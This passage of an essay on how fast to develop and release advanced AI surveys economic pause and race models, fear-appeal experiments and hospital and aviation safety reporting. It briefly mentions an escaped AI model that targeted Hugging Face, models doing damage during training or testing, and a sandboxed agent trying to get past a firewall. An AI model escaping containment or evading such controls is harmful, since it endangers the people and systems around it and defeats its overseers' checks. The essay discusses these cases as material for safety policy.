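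In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classes Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, partly because it leaves out future generations. His table also gives waits of several years if today's risk is 50%, unless safety work is very slow.

### Tests can bring a launch forward

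In a more detailed version, Bostrom lets the speed of safety work vary. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. In one schedule, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% for the next year, and slowly after that. The best pause is then often between about four and 16 months, after the system is built but before its full release. He sums this up as moving quickly to build AGI and slowly to release it.

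Bostrom then added safety tests. A system whose true risk is 20% fails each test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures reveal a very dangerous system. He compared decision-makers with and without such tests in eight scenarios. The tests improved the expected outcome in all eight, but they delayed the average launch in only four. In one of those four, the average wait doubled from 1.5 years to 3 and the risk at launch fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, the average wait fell from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allowed an early launch that a decision-maker without tests would not have risked. The average risk at launch rose slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%.

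Testing takes longer than launching immediately, but it can save years if the alternative is holding back out of ignorance. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

### Higher incomes or longer lives

In Bostrom's model nearly all the benefit of AI is longer life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with higher incomes instead. He supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by *g* = 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a chance δ of ending humanity. People should keep using it until

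*v* = *g*/δ

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is already below 6, and people should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, *g*/δ is 10. They should then carry on until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10, since richer people have more to lose by dying.

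How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Another common assumption is that well-being has a ceiling, however high income rises. In Jones's main example of this kind, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

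Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking to get the technology at all. With the same ceiling on well-being, the limits are:

| What AI delivers | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% |
| Unlimited income at once | 7.1% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 29% |

Even unlimited wealth adds little, because people's well-being soon nears its ceiling. Longer life adds a great deal, because a life saved from cancer directly offsets a life lost to a catastrophe. This is why Bostrom's limits are so high. The loss from delay therefore depends heavily on the product, and delaying a better office assistant by a month is a much smaller loss than delaying a cure.

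People can disagree about how fast to develop AI even when they agree about the risk. In Jones's model, poor people gain more well-being from growth than rich people do, so they should accept more risk. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about the old and the sick, who may not live to see a safer launch.

Jones calls the risk figures in his model "completely made up", and he leaves out safety research. He notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported a fault in the code behind the table of best pauses. The code had selected answers that were better than similar ones without checking the whole range. In the corrected results, a pause is best in some cases where the table had shown none.

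### Risk from time and risk from progress

Waiting can bring dangers besides disease and old age. A world that already has nuclear weapons or capable AI runs some risk every month it keeps them. Researchers call this *state* risk because it comes from being in a certain state. *Step* risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new state, as when a company trains a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

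The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a distinction of this kind to argue that faster progress can make humanity safer. The basic accounting needs the idea of a *hazard rate*, the chance per month that disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Ignoring safety research for the moment, the total hazard is

*H* = (state hazard at each level of technology × months spent there) + (hazard of each step)

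summed over all the levels, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−*H*). Speed appears only in the first part.

Suppose a period of progress carries a state hazard of 0.1% for each month it lasts, and the steps taken during it add another 3% risk in total. The total risk is 5% if the period lasts 20 months but 4% if it lasts ten, because people take the same steps and are exposed to the state hazard for half as long.

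Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Danger may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. In a later version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

This conclusion applies only to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up safety technology along with everything else, whereas pacing AI slows only capability. In the example above, if ten extra months let researchers halve both kinds of hazard, the total risk on the slow path would be 2.5%, lower than on the fast one. The argument is also weaker if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, for instance because engineers skip checks. It is a better argument against stopping all research than against testing a model for longer.

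### Gan's model of pacing

Whether slowing down helps therefore depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around that unknown. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit how late AI arrives, so that a rival does not take the lead.

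The company in the model has a growing supply of *compute*, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. It divides the compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The monthly hazard is

hazard = [state hazard + step hazard × speed] × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both kinds of hazard depend on how capable the model is. Safety knowledge shrinks both in the same proportion, and whatever researchers learn now keeps protecting people from later models. *Safety productivity* is the rate at which research adds to *S*.

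Gan's main example covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. It takes 18 months at full speed. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each, and no stage may arrive more than 12 months late. The arithmetic then runs:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, disaster would come after 11 days on average.
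2. This is about 57 times the cap, so researchers must halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If the company gave all its compute to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The whole job would take 17.2 months.
4. The company has at most 30 months, which are the 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

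At half the assumed productivity, for example, the job would take more than 34 months, and a regulator would have to loosen the cap or let the rival catch up. If a shorter lead allowed only three months of delay, the company would have 21 months in all, and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.82.

A company that puts all its compute into safety research never builds the final model, so passing the 0.57 test is not enough. Gan therefore describes a policy that combines safety research with development. For the first 12 months, all compute goes to safety research. The company's compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the normal development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until the work is finished.

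This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and they get nothing for the first two and a half years. Gan's paper does not settle whether a better-designed policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

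If better evidence about productivity let the regulator rule out values below the one Gan assumes, the company could stop for seven and a half months instead of a year and keep serving customers afterwards. The loss over five years would fall to 4.1%, with a remaining risk of about 8%.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down does harm. One of the rules Gan studied limits capability research to 7.7% of total compute, which stretches the 18 months to 30. In that case, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models.

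### Which of Gan's numbers are guesses

Gan says that the figures in the example are not estimates. Most come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance if outside assessors enforce a limit on risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
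| Delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Division of compute at full speed | 45%, 50% and 5% | Gan's illustration |
| Balance of state and step hazard | Equal | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3% | Gan's calculation from the judgments above |

The last row matters most. Gan got it by assuming that a 12-month pause causes the fall from 75% to 40%, then working out how productive safety research would have to be to produce that fall. The model therefore shows what follows if the AI Futures Project is right about how much a year of caution would help, but it isn't independent evidence that pacing works. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Gan treats Amodei's view that such research now achieves far more than it did a few years ago as a reason for optimism,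 but not as a number that a regulator can use.

The 75% starting risk matters less than it seems to. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher gives a figure between 5% and 10%, though in answer to a broader question. When Gan reran the example with lower starting risks and lowered the cap to match, the required productivity did not change. If the results are scaled down in the same way, the policy that cut the risk from 75% to 8% would cut a 5% risk to roughly 0.3%.

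Gan does not convert lost services into lives, but the break-even calculation allows a rough comparison. Even if AI would end all deaths, a 12-month delay would mean that about 0.7% of the people now alive die before it arrives. A policy that lowers extinction risk by four to five percentage points would easily justify that loss. If the starting risk were 1%, the same policy would lower it by a little over 0.9 points and would barely break even. If safety research were useless, no length of delay would be worthwhile.

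### When to pause

Gan and Bostrom disagree about the best time to pause. Bostrom would develop AGI quickly and pause just before release, when researchers have the real system to study. In Gan's main example, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Later pauses help less, and after about month 16 or 17 even a short one makes things worse. The company is then holding a very dangerous model while it waits, and what it learns can reduce only the small part of the total risk that is still ahead.

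Gan also tested assumptions closer to Bostrom's, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date. The best starting date then moves to about month nine, but waiting until then lowers the remaining chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

The models differ mainly in how dangerous they assume a finished but unreleased system is. In most of Bostrom's versions, the system adds no danger before release, so the only harm from a late pause is the deaths from ordinary causes that occur in the meantime. In Gan's, the danger grows with the system's abilities. Hobbhahn's warning that an AI model can do damage during training or internal tests supports Gan's assumption. If that assumption is right, a company should do much of its safety work before it builds its most capable model, and leave less of it for a final check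 before release.

Pausing too early carries risks that Gan's model leaves out. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one later, when it would help. He also thinks that loud warnings followed by no disaster could discredit the people who gave them. A third risk is that chips and methods keep improving during a pause, so that progress afterwards comes in a sudden and more dangerous burst.

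### Races and the fear of losing

All these models have a single decision-maker, or a company that obeys its regulator, but real companies also have to consider their competitors. The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.

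The model also has a number for enmity. It is 1 if a team thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster, and 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins. With two teams that know each other's skill, the leader ends up choosing

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The leader can slow down for safety until the rival would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At 0.2 the leader can afford complete safety.

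In this model, fear of the rival directly reduces precaution, even though the technology is equally dangerous throughout, and a longer lead increases precaution. Currie's draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) similarly finds that a team far enough ahead may be able to take as much care as society would want and still win. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leader to use some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

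Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's abilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a new reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates Clark's call for companies to publish more, because reports of hazards may encourage testing, but companies that learn of a rival's breakthrough may test less.

It might seem that a large enough danger would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. The argument is easiest to follow in a simplified version with two teams. Let *V* be the prize for deploying AGI first, *I* the cost of deploying it, *p* the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and *D* the harm that the catastrophe does to each team. The loser gets no prize. If a team is sure that its rival will deploy, its choices are worth:

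- deploy first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*
- wait: −*pD*

The team deploys if the first is larger. The harm *D* appears in both lines and cancels out, so the condition is (1 − *p*)*V* > *I*. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost 10, the chance of catastrophe 20% and the harm 1,000. Deploying is worth −130 and waiting is worth −200, so the team deploys, although both teams would be better off, at zero, if neither did. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad would not change the choice, so a team can be terrified of AI and still skip its tests. Tan calls the conditions in which rational teams deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

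The result depends on each team's certainty that the other will go ahead. If there is a chance *q* that the rival deploys while the team waits, then with the numbers above waiting is worth −200*q*, and the team should wait if *q* is below 65%. Fear of the hazard matters again once there is a fair chance that the rival will also wait, so inspections that let each side check on the other could restore the effect of fear. Tan contrasts the argument with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals choose whether to race at all. In that model a large enough danger makes cooperation stable, but Tan replies that companies are already racing.

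The cancellation also assumes that *p* is the same whoever deploys. A team that tests more than its rival has a lower *p*. The larger the potential catastrophe, the more reason that team has to deploy first, but every team can believe that it has the lower *p*.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to everyone, because a penalty that falls on one team does not cancel out. Tan accepts that nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but expects the threat of liability to deter reckless releases anyway, because the same faults cause smaller accidents that people survive. This is plausible for a company that expects smaller accidents first, but much less so for one that expects either success or the end of the world. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed 45% of the winnings, neither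 team would gain by rushing to go first.

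## Experiments on how fear changes judgment and precaution

Models of an AI race represent fear of a catastrophe as a number that each team weighs against the prize for winning. Psychologists have studied how fear affects people, usually by frightening some of them and comparing their choices with other people's. These experiments are relevant to the claim that fear of a hazard causes more testing, although nearly all the subjects were members of the public.

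### Fear and anger

People can react to the same danger with fear or with anger, and the two have opposite effects on caution. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred gambles. This was true whether people already felt the emotion or the researchers induced it. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

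Lerner and Keltner propose that each emotion carries a judgment about the situation, which people then apply to other decisions. Anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, and fear with a sense of lacking both. The effect also appears outside questionnaires. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) describes an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which angry people took more risks than fearful ones when gambling with real stakes.

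After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and colleagues tested the idea on a national sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 (*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003). To cause fear or anger, they used clips of media coverage chosen in pilot tests (*Security Perception*, 2008). Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and anger did the reverse. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap.

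Fear made people more cautious in one experiment, but probably less accurate. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), respondents estimated a 20% chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them in the next year. If they had been right, attacks would have directly affected about 57 million Americans. Fear pushed up estimates that were already much too high. People's emotions about the attacks also changed their estimates of unrelated risks, such as catching the flu. A frightened AI company might likewise add many precautions that do little good.

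Anger can also lead people to support strict rules. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry people supported tougher policies than fearful people did, even though they generally thought further attacks were less likely. So public support for tough measures against AI companies after an accident wouldn't show that people had become more afraid of AI.

### When fear leads to action

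The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model* in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes change behaviour and sometimes fail. It has four steps:

1. People judge how serious a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message.
2. If it seems serious, they ask whether they can carry out the recommended action (*self-efficacy*) and whether it would work (*response efficacy*).
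3. If they answer yes to both, they act to reduce the danger.
4. If not, they try to reduce the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing whoever warned them.

On this theory, fear will lead an engineer to test a model only if their team can run the test and the test could reveal the fault. Kokotajlo thinks nobody can scale AI up safely, which leaves people with a threat and little remedy, so some may stop listening. Amodei gives people a reason to act by pairing his warning with the claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

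Researchers have tested *fear appeals*, messages that try to change behaviour by stressing a danger, for decades. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour differed by 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means that the average person who saw the frightening message moved further towards its advice than about 61% of the comparison group. Results varied widely between studies, but statistical checks gave no sign that missing studies had inflated the average.

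The effect depended on the content of the message and the action it recommended:

| Type of message or action | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assures people that they can act or that acting works | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
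| Recommends looking for a problem | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.49 | 40 |
| Recommends prevention or healthy habits | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 208 |

These are comparisons between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain some of the gaps.

Fear appeals had roughly twice the effect when they assured people that they could do something effective. They still worked on average without that assurance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. But Peters, Ruiter and Kok concluded in a 2013 meta-analysis that threats change behaviour only when efficacy is high, meaning that people believe they can respond effectively. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes and intentions.

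Individual experiments conflict on whether a threat works better with a message about efficacy. In a 2009 study of anti-smoking messages by Wong and Cappella, a stronger threat had no effect when efficacy was low (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (*d* = 0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. But in a 1987 study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the threat worked best without an efficacy message (*d* = 1.42), although each comparison had only 40 people. Both sides agree that a warning works better with a believable remedy, which is enough reason to favour warnings that point to a particular test.

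The difference between one-time and repeated actions also matters for AI. If engineers react as these subjects did, fear will more easily lead them to delay a launch, which takes one decision, than to spend years carefully running thousands of tests on every new version of a model. A company can partly solve this problem by making the tests a fixed condition of release while people are still afraid, because that also takes one decision.

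Checking for a problem, for instance through cancer screening, resembles safety testing because the result may be unwelcome. In these studies, fear encouraged people to check about as much as it encouraged prevention, though it could plausibly have put them off checking.

Warnings about AI often stress the severity of a catastrophe. Messages that stressed only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (interval −0.08 to 0.42). When messages also stressed that the reader was at risk, the interval for behaviour was 0.24 to 0.63. By analogy, showing engineers that their own model can break into a hospital's computers may lead to more testing than warning them about the end of the world.

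In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

Most of these experiments measured the effect of frightening messages rather than fear itself. Such messages also give people information, who may act on that alone. Researchers measured fear in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation but changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations.

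### Messages about AI risk

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common criticism that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

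In two of the experiments, the items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. However, reading five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. A company could also still move money or researchers' time from one problem to another, even if people's concern did not shift.

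Believing in a risk also doesn't determine what people want done about it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's online summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment on this question. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about existential risk ("x-risk"), a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

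All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hopeful article was persuasive because readers found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. That fits Witte's model, in which people act when they believe the remedy will work. The frightening article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

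The experiment used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may explain part of the result. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the results suggest that a frightened public may be more willing to slow AI down than to design better rules for it.

Details that frighten people can also mislead them about the size of a risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories based on statistics, because readers found them more vivid. This supports Sunstein's complaint that fear depends on what comes easily to mind.

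A real accident may persuade people who dismiss predictions. In July and August 2026, the messaging consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of American conservatives and liberals, who used a dial to rate scripts as they heard them. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's escaped model, whose targets included the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious found that catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

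The consultancy also changed other parts of the script and didn't randomly assign people to the versions, so it can't isolate the effect of the incident. In the first round, participants supported government testing of AI systems and five other measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that is typical, supporters of mandatory tests don't need to frighten people with talk of extinction.

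In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion from a survey of 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers want to mobilise the public and suggest that reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of that theory and found no clear support for them. A simpler explanation is that people care more about dangers they can picture in their own lives. The survey compared messages only with one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might still change minds.

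Persuasion can also raise support for AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists had this effect.

### Experiments on AI professionals

Engineers may react differently from the public, because they know more about the technology and often already have an opinion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, about two thirds of them academic researchers. Each person rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology and came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Field chose Aschenbrenner's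 scenario for its emotional force. The fourth passage was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe.

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the emotional passage had much the same effect as the magazine article. Field suggests that experts hold settled views and may be defensive about them. But the study could not rule out a modest effect, because only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect as large as Tannenbaum's average, though asking everyone both before and after the reading improves the odds somewhat.

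Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", so most rejected this common argument against testing without having to be frightened first. But only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and those who did may care more about safety than their colleagues.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 also changed few experts' views. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the talk. Nine of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Ten people are too few to show much, and the study had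 no comparison group.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment on AI researchers and members of the public that varied safeguards instead of fear. Respondents imagined working for a company whose largest model they had come to believe was conscious, and rated their support for the project. The safeguards described in the scenario clearly affected support, accounting for about 12% of the variation across the two groups combined. Because the company was imaginary, respondents could approve of safeguards without doing the much harder work of building them.

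None of these experiments involved frightened engineers testing a system. To study this directly, researchers could give teams of engineers the same model with several hidden faults, some serious and some trivial, and show half the teams a convincing account of a recent accident. They could then count the tests each team ran, the serious faults it found, the false alarms it raised and the days it took. If the frightened teams ran more tests but found no more serious faults, fear would have caused delay without making the model safer.

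Even that trial would leave out much of the pressure engineers face at work. Volunteers don't have a manager waiting for a launch or a rival about to release a similar product. They also risk nothing by admitting a mistake, whereas employees who report errors may have to consider the effect on their careers.

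## Field studies of fear inside hazardous workplaces

Researchers have spent decades studying hospitals, aviation and the American space agency NASA, where workers can damage their careers by admitting mistakes that could kill someone if hidden. These studies lack the controls of an experiment, but they show how people behave under real pressure.

### Worry as a working habit

Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates research on *high-reliability organisations* to the mid-1980s. Roberts and two Berkeley colleagues, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, then described what people in such organisations do from moment to moment, including a habit of *preoccupation with failure*.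 According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, these organisations "worry chronically" about errors hidden in their everyday work.

The worry leads to more testing in four steps:

1. Someone notices a small anomaly and reports it.
2. Colleagues treat it as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere, as the University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* advises, and don't simply fix the one fault.
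3. They test again, including parts that seemed to work.
4. If nothing surprising happens for a long time, they become suspicious of their own checks.

If a firewall stops a sandboxed AI agent from reaching an outside website, a relaxed team might record that the firewall worked, while a worried team would ask why the agent tried, repeat the test many times and check what would have happened without the firewall. Near misses like this are valuable because they are more common than accidents. If there are 99 near misses for every accident, a team that investigates only accidents loses 99 earlier chances to find the fault.

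The equivalent for managers is *chronic unease*, a constant wariness about risk. *Chronic unease for safety in managers* (Fruhen, Flin and McLeod, 2014) found little agreement on what the term meant and drew five components from descriptions in nine articles. *'Chronic unease' for safety in senior managers* (Fruhen and Flin, 2016) then explored these components in interviews with 27 senior managers. Two of the components are traits, pessimism and a tendency to worry. The other three are abilities: vigilance, flexible thinking and "requisite imagination", which means picturing how things could go wrong. A company that hires anxious people therefore gets only part of what it needs. Requisite imagination is close to Jonas's use of fear, because both help people decide where to look.

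*Chronic unease*, a page from the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, recommends unease but acknowledges that it can raise needless concerns and slow decisions. Unease is also hard to maintain when nothing goes wrong.

The evidence that worry prevents accidents is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common. That method leaves out organisations that worried just as much and had an accident anyway, as well as careless ones that were lucky. Luck matters a great deal when accidents are rare. A plant with a 1% chance of a major accident each year has a 90% chance of going a decade without one, and a plant with three times that annual risk still has a 74% chance.

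The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that when a system's parts interact in complex ways and trouble spreads quickly between them, its structure matters more than its staff's habits. If he was right, an AI company would gain more from reducing its sandbox's connections to the outside than from making its testers more vigilant.

Comparing many similar workplaces is a better test than studying a few successful ones. Vogus and Sutcliffe compared hospital nursing units in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, and they cite earlier research in which high-reliability habits among nurses improved patient safety. They measured safety by the number of medication errors that staff reported, which is hard to interpret because it also depends on whether nurses are willing to report errors.

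### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that, across eight hospital units, detected drug error rates were higher where staff gave their unit and its nurse manager better ratings. She had expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to be making more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

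Edmondson's explanation was that the rate reflects two things at once:

detected errors = errors made × share that comes to light

If an open unit makes 20 errors and records 90% of them, while a punitive unit makes 40 and records 5%, the records will show 18 errors in the open unit and two in the punitive one. The punitive unit will look nine times as safe, although it makes twice as many errors.

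To find out whether something like this was happening, Edmondson had a second researcher interview and observe the staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses told him that documenting mistakes was normal. They also said that mistakes were serious "because of the toxicity of the drugs", so nobody should be afraid to speak up. In a stricter unit, a nurse who had made an error recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson called the atmosphere there *psychological safety*.

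The nurses who reported most feared the drugs much more than they feared their managers. Their fear of the drugs gave them a reason to report, but nurses in the stricter units had a reason to stay silent because they feared blame.

The study shows that a count of reported errors can't rank workplaces by safety unless we know how willing people are to report. It doesn't prove that the better-led units were safer, because nobody knows how many errors each unit made. Even if all of the best-led unit's errors were reported, it was safer than the worst-led unit only if more than 90% of the latter's errors went unreported. That is possible, but eight units are too few to settle the question. An AI company that discloses many incidents may likewise be more dangerous than a rival that discloses none, or it may only be more honest.

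Edmondson also found large differences between units in the same hospital, which she attributed to particular doctors and nurse managers. An AI company with a single written policy could similarly have one team that discusses its failures and another that hides them.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, advised managers to "drive out fear". He meant the fear that keeps employees from asking questions or reporting trouble. Edmondson's findings on nurses support that advice, as long as managers don't also remove the worry that makes a nurse check a dose twice.

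### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation has tried to separate these two fears since 1976. In 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain that a crew from another airline had narrowly missed. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that the crew's airline had warned its own pilots but not other companies. The government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near misses and other problems from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

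The system separates the people who collect reports from the people who can punish. NASA receives the reports and removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for most of the system. Under its *Business Rules*, the FAA may not use a report to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities.

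A pilot who breaks a rule can also avoid a penalty by reporting it. The conditions include sending the report within ten days and having no violation in the previous five years (NASA, 2021). The protection doesn't cover violations that show a pilot is unqualified. Within those limits, fear of blame encourages reporting, because a pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude and is worried about a suspension has a selfish reason to tell NASA.

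By 2012 the system had received a million reports without a breach of confidentiality, its director told the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA (2012)). She also said the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

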